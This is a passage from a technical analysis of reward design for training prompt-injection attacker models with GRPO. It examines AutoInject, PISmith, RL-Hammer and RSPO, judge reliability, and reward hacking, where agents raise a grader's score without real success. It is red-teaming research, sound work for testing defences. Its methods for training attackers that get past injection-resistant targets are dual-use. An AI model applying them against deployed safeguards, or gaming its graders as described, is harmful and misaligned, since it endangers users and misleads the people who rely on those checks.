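3. A feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads the goal, the context, the candidate and a reference, which is the highest-scoring candidate so far. It writes out its reasoning, then answers 1 if the candidate seems more likely to work than the reference and 0 otherwise.
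4. The program takes the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the two answers and computes the preference score, P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)).
5. The program adds the scores into a single reward:

   R = 0.7 × success + 0.3 × utility + w × preference

6. A candidate that beats the highest reward so far becomes the new reference.
7. GRPO updates the attacker from the eight rewards. Training on the task stops when a candidate scores 1 on both success and utility, or when the budget runs out.

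The weight w falls as training uses up its budget of 260 tests. It is 0.8 for the first 10%, 0.5 up to 30%, 0.3 up to 50% and 0.1 after that. Chen and colleagues chose this schedule because the comparison is most useful while successes are rare.

Suppose that early in training, all eight candidates fail and the target completes the user's request each time. Without the preference score, every reward is 0.3 and GRPO has no learning signal. If the preference scores run from 0.3 to 0.7, the rewards run from 0.54 to 0.86 and rank the candidates.

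The feedback model predicts that ranking from the text of the candidates, without the target's responses, so it can consistently give higher scores to a style of attack that has no effect on this target. Its predictions still seem somewhat informative, since AutoInject's success rate on the harder of two targets was 36.6% with the preference score and 25.0% without it.

The utility term can also rank failed attempts, but the ranking has little to do with the attack. A failed candidate gets 0.3 if it has no effect on the target, because the target still completes the user's request, and 0 if it confuses the target so that the request isn't completed. AutoInject's reward is therefore not purely binary even without the preference score, and when every candidate in a group fails, it favours harmless text.

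The moving reference can also make rewards depend on the order in which candidates arrive, because in the published algorithm it can change partway through a group. Suppose two equally good candidates arrive one after the other. The first might score 0.8 against a weak reference and replace it. The second is then compared with the first and scores about 0.5, only because it came later.

The reference can also get stuck. It starts out empty, so the first candidate becomes the reference by default. If that candidate fails with a utility of 1 and a preference score of 0.95, its reward is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1.06. Once w has dropped to 0.5, no failed candidate can get a reward above 0.8, so none can replace the reference, even if the feedback model strongly prefers it. A developer could avoid both problems by keeping the reference fixed within each group and choosing the next one by direct comparison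 instead of by comparing rewards with an old one.

The algorithm makes one comparison per candidate, which is eight per update, although the paper's runtime appendix lists one per update. Either way, calls to the target take up most of the running time.

### Keeping successes above failures

Adding a grade to the success score can put a good failure above a poor success. For a reward of the form

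R = success + w × grade, with grades from 0 to 1,

failures earn between 0 and w, and successes earn between 1 and 1 + w. Every success outranks every failure as long as w is below 1. With w at 0.5, the best possible failure earns 0.5 and the worst possible success earns 1.

AutoInject's reward has three parts, but the same test applies. The worst success breaks the user's request and has a preference score of 0, so it earns 0.7. The best failure completes the request and has a preference score of 1, so it earns 0.3 + w. Successes stay on top only if w is below 0.4:

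| Share of budget used | w | Best possible failure | Worst possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% or more | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The order can therefore reverse during the first 30% of the budget, when a lone success is most valuable. Suppose one candidate succeeds but breaks the user's request and has a preference score of 0.2, for a reward of 0.86. The other seven fail, leave the request intact and have preference scores of 0.8, for rewards of 0.94. The success has the lowest reward in the group and gets an advantage of −2.65, so GRPO makes the only attack that worked less likely. Such reversals need a large gap in preference scores or a difference in utility. If all candidates have the same utility, a failure can earn a higher reward than a success only while w is 0.8, and only if its preference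 score is more than 0.875 higher. A developer could rule out reversals by starting w just below 0.4.

A reward that passes this test at each step can still fail it over a whole attempt. *AMDKernelVault* gives the model three turns to write a kernel in the Triton language and adds up the rewards, multiplying the second turn's by 0.6 and the third's by 0.36. An attempt that compiles on every turn but never gives a correct answer earns 0.4 + 0.24 + 0.144 = 0.784. An attempt that fails to compile on the first two turns and produces a correct kernel on the third earns 0.36 × 1.4 = 0.504, plus any speed bonus. The second attempt scores higher only if its kernel runs more than about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline.

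Scoring failed and successful attempts in separate bands keeps every success ranked above every failure. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics problems by rescaling a reward model's scores so that wrong answers lie between −α and α, and correct answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. The bands stay separate only if α + β is below 1, but the paper allows α and β each to be as large as 1. On problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, a four-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with this method, 57.1 with a binary checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The reward model alone did worst even though it gave the densest signal. In a separate test on hard problems, it accepted 46% of wrong answers at one pass threshold.

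Ranking individual attempts correctly doesn't ensure that training will favour the attacker with the higher success rate, because training maximises average reward. With w = 0.5, an attacker that never succeeds but always earns a grade of 0.9 has an average reward of 0.45. An attacker that succeeds 20% of the time, with a grade of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, averages only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, even though every success still outranks every failure. In this example, the attacker that sometimes succeeds has the higher average only if w is below about 0.29.

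A smaller w reduces this risk, but under standard GRPO it doesn't weaken the update from an all-failed group. Every reward in that group is w × grade, and GRPO cancels any factor shared by the whole group, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.9.

### When tiny differences produce full-sized updates

The same cancellation magnifies errors in the grades. Suppose a judge gives four hopeless attempts grades of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. Grades of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would give the same advantages. GRPO makes a full-sized update from the small differences even when they are only noise in the judge's scoring. That noise may average out over many groups, but it can outweigh a rare real success elsewhere in the batch.

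Several changes to the calculation reduce this effect. The table applies them to the four grades above and to a group of eight with one success worth 1 and seven failures worth 0:

| Treatment | Largest advantage among the four near-identical failures | Advantage of the lone success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard division | 1.41 | 2.65 |
| Add 0.01 to the standard deviation | 0.59 | 2.57 |
| Add 0.1 to the standard deviation | 0.09 | 2.03 |
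| No division | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Round grades to the nearest 0.1 first | 0 | 2.65 |

Adding 0.1 to the standard deviation shrinks the noise to about a fifteenth while keeping three-quarters of the lone success's advantage. Rounding removes the noise in this example, but grades of 0.149 and 0.151 round to different values, and GRPO would then give them clearly different advantages. Averaging several grades for each attempt helps if the attempts really differ in quality, but if they don't, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever noise remains.

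The rescaling in *Hybrid Reinforcement* has the same weakness, since it spreads the rewards for a group's wrong answers across the whole band, however similar the answers are. With α at 0.1, the four grades become 0, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Tao and colleagues also multiply all the rewards for a problem by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. That factor would shrink the rewards in nearly uniform groups, but standard GRPO cancels any multiplier shared by the whole group.

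Liu and colleagues found in *AMDKernelVault* that training collapsed when advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation. They attribute this to groups in which most rewards were 0 or 0.4, where the division turned small differences into large, unstable updates. Removing the division fixed the problem and let the size of a reward affect the size of the update. In a group of eight where one kernel compiles and the rest fail, the compiling kernel's advantage is 0.35 without the division, while a lone correct kernel with no speed bonus gets 1.23. With the division, both get 2.65.

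The paper lists removing the division by the standard deviation as critical but, as with the compilation credit, reports no accuracy figures for it. It also gives typical advantages of about 0.5 without the division and about 0.00000001 with it, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages a typical size of 1 when the rewards in a group clearly differ, so values near zero suggest groups with equal rewards, where removing the division would not help. The collapse did occur in training, but it is less certain that the division caused it.

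### What potential-based shaping guarantees

There is an older way to add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising a state s is. Each step from s to the next state s′ earns a bonus of

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The policies that are optimal with this bonus are exactly those that were optimal without it, even if Φ is a poor estimate. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from scaling the reward by a positive constant, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of hand-made bonuses to rewards that did not have this form.

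The guarantee holds because the bonuses cancel over an attempt. With no discounting (γ = 1) and states s₀ to s_T, they sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total discounted bonus as γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). For tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no later step would subtract a non-zero final potential. That could change which policy is best. With a final potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). All attempts on a task start from the same state, so they get the same total bonus, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean.

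In the office example, suppose the potential is 0.25 for each subtask completed. Attempt D completed three subtasks and then wrote to the wrong person, so its bonuses are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, followed by −0.75 when the attempt ends. Attempt B earns 0.25 for opening the calendar and −0.25 at the end. Both total zero, as do the other two attempts, so GRPO has nothing to rank and the group still produces no update. Taking the potential from a grader that improves during training would not change this, since *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes.

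Shaping helps algorithms that store estimates of how valuable each action is. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several such algorithms, adding shaping bonuses has the same effect as starting with better estimates. GRPO stores no such estimates, so it can't benefit in this way when it receives only a total reward at the end of each attempt.

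Crediting each step separately stops the bonuses from cancelling within an attempt, but the effect depends on which rewards each step receives. If a step receives all the reward that follows it, its total in a failed attempt is −Φ(s), where s is the state before the step. This term acts as a baseline, so updates from an all-failed group change the weights but average to zero. If a step receives only its own bonus, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the update favours steps that raise the potential, but the original guarantee no longer applies. *PGPO* (2026) uses such one-step differences for agents that act over many turns, with potentials estimated from groups of attempts. If those estimates count only successes, they are all zero before the first success, as they were for VinePPO.

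Estimating step credit can also take a lot of compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scored the steps of mathematics solutions by sampling four continuations from each of five points. These continuations used 91% of the tokens generated. The step-level reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. It trailed by 14.3 points when both methods generated the same number of tokens, because it had made only 50 updates while ordinary GRPO had made 584. At equal training time it trailed by 7.8 points. A comparison therefore has to count the tokens and time used to produce the denser reward. The model could already solve some of the problems, so the experiment does not show what happens when a binary reward produces no updates.

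A grade at the end of an attempt avoids those continuations, but the guarantee does not cover a grade that helps. An all-failed group produces an update only if the grade gives some failures a higher total than others, which a valid shaping bonus cannot do. Potential-based shaping would keep the attacker that succeeds 20% of the time ahead of the one that never succeeds, but a final grade weighted at 0.5 puts it behind, with an average reward of 0.3 against 0.45.

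## Checking that a graded reward leads to real success

The main danger of a graded reward is reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

### A high grade on a dead end

Suppose the office agent can book a room using either of two forms. The quick form finds and books a suitable room but has no field for the organiser's address, so the confirmation never goes out. Every attempt with this form therefore fails, with a grade of 0.75. The full form includes the address, but in 95% of attempts the agent fails after finding a room and earns 0.5. In the other 5%, it succeeds and earns 1.

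The quick form has an average grade of 0.75 and the full form 0.525, so an agent that learns to use only the quick form raises its average grade while its success rate falls to zero. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) quotes a definition from Skalse and colleagues under which a substitute reward is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The milestone grade does not meet this definition, although each milestone is a real part of the job.

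Under standard GRPO, adding the grade to the success score with a small weight w does not fix this, even though the full form has the higher average reward whenever w is below about 0.22. In a group with four attempts of each kind, all eight fail 81% of the time. Each quick-form attempt then gets an advantage of +1 and each full-form attempt gets −1, however small w is. When one full-form attempt succeeds and w is tiny, each quick-form attempt gets an advantage of only about −0.38. On average, the updates therefore push the model toward the quick form, which is a dead end. Without the division by the standard deviation, the updates would follow the average reward, and a w below about 0.22 would be enough.

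*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real, harmless case in which a program was rewriting an agent's prompt to raise a judge model's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the program wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them, which raised the score without adding meaning. Similarly, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often maximise an imperfect score without really succeeding.

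### Training on the grade alone

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. In one experiment they used GRPO with only a dense reward. This reward came from a second model, which had learned to score each step so that the scores in an attempt add up to the attempt's final outcome. The agent's success rate rose and then fell, while its average dense reward kept climbing.

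The second model had learned from real outcomes, so a grade can be informative at first and mislead later. A likely reason is that training moved the agent towards attempts unlike those the second model had learned from. The evidence is a pair of curves from one small model, which already succeeded fairly often on the same task, reaching about 65% with ordinary GRPO and the outcome reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the rise in a model's grade was false. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models marked the same answers but took no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited rubric items that all three stronger models rejected.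 That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

The training reward did not reveal the decline, because it peaked at or near the end of every run, even though the stronger models' scores had peaked much earlier under the weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge was best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. AutoInject usually takes its preference scores from GPT-4o-mini too, though comparing two candidates is a different task from grading against a rubric.

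A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a good deal, keeping the share of false credit between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. But even a better judge can't enforce criteria that the rubric leaves out. When the model was trained with this judge, the three evaluation models preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts if they had the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much these results vary between runs.

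A plain reward tied to the goal can avoid such errors if the agent receives it often enough. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared five rewards for agents that defend simulated computer networks. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. The researchers trained 25 agents for each reward and setting. They scored every agent by the number of machines the intruder held at each step, regardless of the reward used in training, so lower scores are better. The networks had 2 to 50 machines in Yawning Titan, the simpler simulator, and 13 in MiniCAGE.

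| Reward | Rule in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan score | MiniCAGE score | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the intruder holds no machine | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the intruder holds every machine | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Both sparse rewards | +1 and −1 as above | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense | −1 for each machine held | 6.29 | – | – |
| Dense with action costs | As above, plus a charge for each defensive action | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

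The dense rewards did clearly worse in Yawning Titan. In MiniCAGE, the standard dense reward penalizes restoring a machine as much as leaving an office server under the intruder's control for one step. Agents trained on it used most of their restorations on those servers and repeatedly let the intruder return to them. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward kept the intruder mostly on ordinary users' machines, which have the fewest privileges.

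The MiniCAGE result is less one-sided than the averages suggest. The standard dense reward did best in the worst 5% of cases, and its agents let the intruder disrupt the most important server 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 for the sparse positive reward and 2.56 for the combined one. The evaluation score is separate from training, but it still reflects its designer's choice to count all machines equally, so it gives no extra weight to that server.

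These results provide little evidence about an attacker with no successes. Each episode starts with an intact or nearly intact network, so a defender earns the positive reward from the beginning. Bates and colleagues give this as one reason the sparse rewards worked, and they do not claim that sparse rewards are always better. The sparse negative reward shows what happens when the signal is scarce. It rarely applies once the defence is moderately competent, and agents trained with it did worst on average in both simulators.

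### How far to trust a judge of attacks

Judging attacks is harder than judging ordinary answers, partly because an attack can distort the target's replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judge models against 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open-weight targets under five attack methods. People rated each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

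For a graded reward to work, the judge mainly has to rank replies correctly. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For replies from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Optimising the attacks for longer did not consistently make people rate the replies as more harmful.

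The study's sample makes the judges look worse than they would over a whole training run. To save on labelling, the researchers kept only replies that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader had scored above 0.5, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. But the remaining replies matter most for a reward, because training reinforces whatever scores well. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the grader was right about only about 22% of the replies it passed. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support the 22% figure.

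A judge can also mistake a real failure by the target for success at the attacker's intended goal. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against the safeguards around a financial-services model, with Claude Opus 4.8 as one of the judges. They selected 274 recorded successes in which the judge's explanation suggested that the target had broken some other rule. One researcher reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved the intended goal. A different judge model rejected 223 of the 274. Because the researchers chose cases that looked suspicious, the count doesn't show how common such errors are.

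The same study trained a small model to imitate the Opus judge, and the model agreed with the judge on 92% of held-out attempts. Agreement with the current judge is a poor reason to trust a new one, because a perfect imitation would have repeated all 274 of the Opus judge's errors.

### Testing a grade before and during training

The first test needs only a stored set of attempts. It can start with those sampled to measure the initial success rates, but should also include attempts from later checkpoints, because a judge can overfit to the examples used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on a 15-directory tuning subset and 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

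After grading the set, the developer checks whether the grades predict success on a retry. A retry can mean rerunning a failed attempt against the target, if the target's replies vary, or letting the attacker revise it once. AUROC is then the probability that an attempt whose retry succeeded had a higher original grade than one whose retry failed, with ties counting as half. If the office agent retries equal numbers of failures from each form, without changing the form, AUROC is about 0.24. That would be worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, because the grade favours attempts that can't succeed.

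If every retry fails against a strong target, the developer can run the same attempts against a slightly easier version, such as one with a single safeguard switched off. A good result there doesn't prove that the grade will work against the full target, where different attempts may succeed. If the developer can test two or three levels of difficulty, a score that drops towards 0.5 as the target gets harder is a sign that the grade may not work against the full target.

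Grades have to be compared with real success separately for each task, because GRPO only compares attempts on the same task. Suppose eight of ten attempts succeed on an easy task and the judge grades all ten at 0.8, while two of ten succeed on a hard task and the judge grades all ten at 0.2. Pooling the tasks gives an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC within each task is 0.5. GRPO gets no training signal from these grades because they are identical within each task.

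This test needs a fair number of successes. With 10 successes and 90 failures, a useless grade could score from about 0.31 to 0.69 by chance. With 50 successes and 450 failures, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58.

Next comes a check on how often the judge contradicts itself. The developer grades every attempt twice and counts how many pairs of attempts on the same task change order. For judges that compare two attempts, the second round should also swap their positions. If grades and errors both follow bell curves, and r is the correlation between the two rounds of grades within a task, the share of pairs that change order is

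arccos(r) / π

When half the variation in grades is noise, the correlation r between two gradings of the same outputs is 0.5, and a third of the pairs change order from one grading to the next. If the grades are pure noise, half do. A high reversal rate is a reason to average several grades or use fewer levels. Even when the rate is low, the judge can be consistently wrong.

Training also needs a success check that never feeds into the reward. Where success leaves a record, such as a tool call with particular arguments, a program can check it. Otherwise, people or a judge from another model family can grade a random sample of attempts. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains attackers for multi-turn conversations, used a separate judge at test time and human ratings. The sample should include both attempts the training judge passed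 and attempts it rejected. If a judge passes 10% of attempts and people confirm 30% of those passes, the corrected success rate is 3%, but that figure leaves out any successes among the attempts the judge rejected.

Training also needs a rule for failed measurements. When the target returns an empty reply or the program can't read the grade, Liu, Kemik and colleagues score the attempt as a failure and leave it out of the update, because a crash could otherwise be mistaken for a successful attack.

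During training, the developer plots the average grade and the independently checked success rate on the same chart, using a fixed set of tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger one. A constant bias toward generous or harsh grades shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, but it can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The developer should stop the run when the grade keeps rising and checked success has fallen from its peak, then go back to the checkpoint with the highest checked success.

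This rule is harder to apply to an attacker that starts with a success rate of zero, because that rate can't fall. Also tracking the attacker's success against the easier target solves the problem, since that rate starts above zero and can drop if the graded reward is teaching the wrong behavior. The developer needs to set a compute limit in advance in case the grade rises for a long time and neither success rate changes. Each checkpoint also needs enough attempts to show a real drop. A fall from 10% to 6% is barely distinguishable from chance with 100 attempts per checkpoint, but clear with 1,000.

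### Limiting the damage

One precaution is to fade out the grade's weight during training, as AutoInject does. This offers little protection in groups where every attempt failed, because standard GRPO's normalization cancels the weight. A fixed schedule can also remove the grade before the first success, so that rewards collapse to zero again. It is safer to drop the grade for each task separately, once that task has enough checked successes to train on the binary reward alone.

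RSPO, short for reward-swap policy optimization, goes further and never trains the final agent on the grade. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The program copies the agent and trains the copy on the dense reward for three updates.
2. The copy generates a batch of attempts, and the program replaces their dense rewards with the real outcomes.
3. The original agent trains for three updates on outcomes alone. Seven-eighths of the data comes from its own attempts, and the rest from the copy's most successful ones.
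4. The program discards the copy and its attempts, and the cycle starts again from the updated agent.

On WebShop, RSPO raised the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 65.1% to 70.6% with GRPO and from 57.3% to 69.3% with PPO. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the GRPO results varied by four to six points between runs, so the 5.5-point GRPO gain could be due to chance. When the copy trained on outcomes instead of the dense reward, success was 64.1%, which suggests that the dense reward led to useful attempts.

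With the paper's settings, one RSPO cycle generates 896 attempts for three counted updates, while plain GRPO generates 384. The comparison holds the number of updates constant, so it doesn't show whether RSPO would still do better with an equal number of attempts. That comparison would be more relevant for an attacker, because most of its running time goes on calls to the target.

RSPO would also need two changes before it could help an attacker with no successes. Its dense reward is learned from outcomes, so it would collapse to zero too, and the graded reward would have to come from another source, such as milestones. Until a copy succeeds, the original agent gets no update from the outcome reward, so each new copy starts from the same place and has only three updates to succeed. The developer would therefore have to let the copy train until it succeeds.

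Coarser grades are the simplest remedy. If the office grader records only whether the agent found a suitable room and whether the whole task succeeded, failures on the two forms get the same grade and the dead end loses its advantage. But those all-failed groups would no longer produce an update, so only 19% of groups with four attempts of each kind would be informative. Coarser grades also don't help if the dead end still gets a higher grade than the route that works.

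The judge's instructions can close some loopholes in rubric grading. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could earn high scores by asserting that they were correct. Its revised prompt tells the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for each content item it marks as satisfied. This lowered the scores of those answers, but the judge still can't catch a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

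### When an imperfect grade is good enough

Despite these warnings, a graded reward can help an attacker stuck at zero even if the grade doesn't stay accurate throughout training. It only has to produce a few real successes, after which training can switch to the binary reward. Raising the success rate from 0.01% to 1% would still leave a very weak attacker, but it would produce nearly a hundred times as many informative groups.

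The RSPO experiments give this reply some support. When the agent trained on the dense reward alone, success rose before it fell, so the grade was useful for a while. In separate runs, plain GRPO reached 61.7% success, while RSPO reached 66.4% with three dense updates per cycle but only matched GRPO with five or ten. The dense reward didn't have to be precise either, since success was still 64.1% with a little random noise added to it. With three times as much noise, success was 60.9%, slightly below plain GRPO.

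However, random noise is a mild error because it doesn't consistently favour one behaviour. In the quick booking form example, the grade does, and it lowers the chance of success from the first update, so stopping early would not help. Training on a grade can also narrow the attacker's attempts to one style before it has found a success, which leaves fewer kinds of attempt for the binary reward to reinforce. The retry test can detect a misleading grade before training starts, and the success rate against an easier target can show within the first few dozen updates whether the grade is helping.

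## Getting the first successes while keeping the binary reward

A developer whose attacker earns only zeros can also keep the binary reward, which measures exactly what matters, and try to make successes more frequent. The right approach depends on whether successes are rare or absent.

Successes are rare if the planned run will probably contain a useful number of them, and absent if it will probably contain almost none. Which case applies depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. At p = 0.0001, a run of 12,800 attempts should contain about one success, and a run of 1.28 million about 128. If successes are rare, the developer needs a training method that learns as much as possible from each one. A better learning rule won't help if successes are absent, because there is almost nothing to learn from, so the developer has to change what the attacker trains on.

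*What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The book concludes that the model could not have learned the task even in principle, but the zeros show only that the success rate was too low for a run of that size to produce one success.

### How rare successes narrow the attacker

In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues trained an attacker with standard GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The average reward stayed near zero while the attacker's entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how unpredictable the attacker's next token is:

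H = −Σ π(token) · log π(token)

It is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.5 when the attacker splits its probability 80 to 20 between two tokens.

The collapse reinforces itself. A lone success in a group of 15 gets an advantage of +3.74, so the update makes all of its wording more likely, including the parts that didn't help it succeed. The attacker then produces more attempts like it and tries fewer new approaches. If the wording works on only a few tasks, most groups soon consist of near-identical failures, and the updates stop before the attacker has found anything better.

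GRPO's KL penalty does not prevent this. It can be split into two parts:

KL(π, reference) = −H(π) + cross-entropy(π, reference)

Minimising the first part keeps attempts varied, but minimising the second pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model that has no effective attacks. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. They found that even a small penalty lowered the attacker's final reward, so they removed it. PISmith also removes the penalty but keeps an entropy bonus.

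### PISmith's two changes

Both of PISmith's changes depend on the mean reward r̄, which for a binary reward is the share of attempts that succeed. With the paper's settings, they use the quantity

u = max(0, (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5)

which is 1 when every attempt fails and falls to 0 once half of them succeed. The changes are:

entropy bonus weight = 0.001 + 0.009u, applied only while H is below 0.5

multiplier on the advantage of each success = 1 + 4u

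The bonus is strongest when successes are scarce. H is capped because, with so little reward to counteract it, the bonus would otherwise push the attacker into writing incoherent text. The multiplier raises the advantage of a single success in 15 attempts from 3.74 to about 16.7 and leaves the advantages of the failures unchanged.

Yin and colleagues say the multiplier stops the many failures from diluting the rare success, but the algebra suggests a different explanation. Using the earlier notation, where s₊ and s₋ are the average log-probability gradients of successes and failures,

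E[s₊] = ∇p / p and E[s₋] = −∇p / (1 − p)

GRPO moves towards s₊ and away from s₋, so on average both parts of the update raise the success rate. When p is 1/15, the success already accounts for 93% of the average update. The multiplier makes that update about 4.2 times as large without changing its direction, so it works much like a higher learning rate for tasks on which the attacker rarely succeeds. The ablation does not include standard GRPO with a higher learning rate, so we can't tell whether that would have worked equally well.

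The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 benchmarks. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Multiplier only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both (PISmith) | 87% |

The multiplier added 4 points on its own and 30 points on top of the entropy bonus. A likely reason is that larger updates towards the first few successes also reduce the variety of the attacker's attempts faster, so the multiplier is useful only when something else preserves that variety. RL-Hammer reached 48% in the same test.

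Successes in these experiments were rare but not absent, since even the attacker trained with standard GRPO ended with a 10% success rate on the training dataset. PISmith reached 95% against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent, a benchmark of single-step tool use, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for standard GRPO. On the longer tasks in AgentDojo, it reached only 24% against the same target. Adding training tasks from a second benchmark raised this to 52%, so part of the shortfall came from narrow training data.

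An attacker can reach a high success rate without regaining variety. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer usually settled on one pattern of attack for every goal, although the pattern differed between runs with different random seeds. When they rewarded variety directly, the attacker raised its scores with superficial changes, such as different letter case, while keeping the same approach. A red team that wants to find several weaknesses may do better to train several attackers.

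### Why more sampling is a limited remedy

As calculated earlier, when p is very small, larger groups do not increase the number of informative groups from the same budget. Resampling has the same limit. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a method called dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose attempts all succeeded or all failed and draws new groups until the batch is full. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the system's changes. Its main purpose was to replace groups in which every attempt succeeded, which became more common as training went on.

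The number of attempts needed to fill a batch depends on how often the attacker succeeds. The table assumes that every task has the same success rate and that each update needs 16 informative groups of eight attempts. Without resampling, an update would use 128 attempts.

| Success rate p | Groups drawn for each informative one | Attempts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | about 220 |
| 0.01 | 13 | about 1,700 |
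| 0.001 | 125 | about 16,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,250 | about 160,000 |
| 0 | never finds one | unlimited |

Every update now has a full batch, but each informative group takes as many attempts to find as before. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling generated up to three to nine times as many samples per batch on school mathematics. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes. That argument is less useful when each call to the attacker's target costs money.

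Resampling also steers training away from the hardest tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, hard tasks are likely to produce uniform groups, which resampling then discards. It instead gives harder tasks more attempts. This is sensible when some tasks have low but positive success rates, but a task with success rate p still needs 1/p attempts on average to produce a success.

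*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid its observed failures instead of strengthening its rare successes. It bases this on a proof that, as p approaches 0, dynamic sampling greatly increases the magnitude of the average advantage for failures while barely changing it for successes. But the average for failures grows mainly because dynamic sampling discards all-failed groups, where every advantage was 0. The advantages in the remaining groups are unchanged and still sum to zero, so this objection is weaker than the one about the extra sampling required.

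In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues argue that dynamic sampling would discard almost every group against a strong defence, though they did not test this. They also rule out methods that adjust the difficulty, because the target is fixed. Wen and colleagues had already partly worked around this limit by adding an easier target.

### Training against a weak and a strong target together

Wen and colleagues first tried two simpler approaches. Training the attacker directly against a robust target produced almost no reward. Training it against an easy target and then switching to the robust one also failed, because the attacker had become too specialised. Partway through training on the easy target, however, the attacker occasionally produced an attack that worked on both targets.

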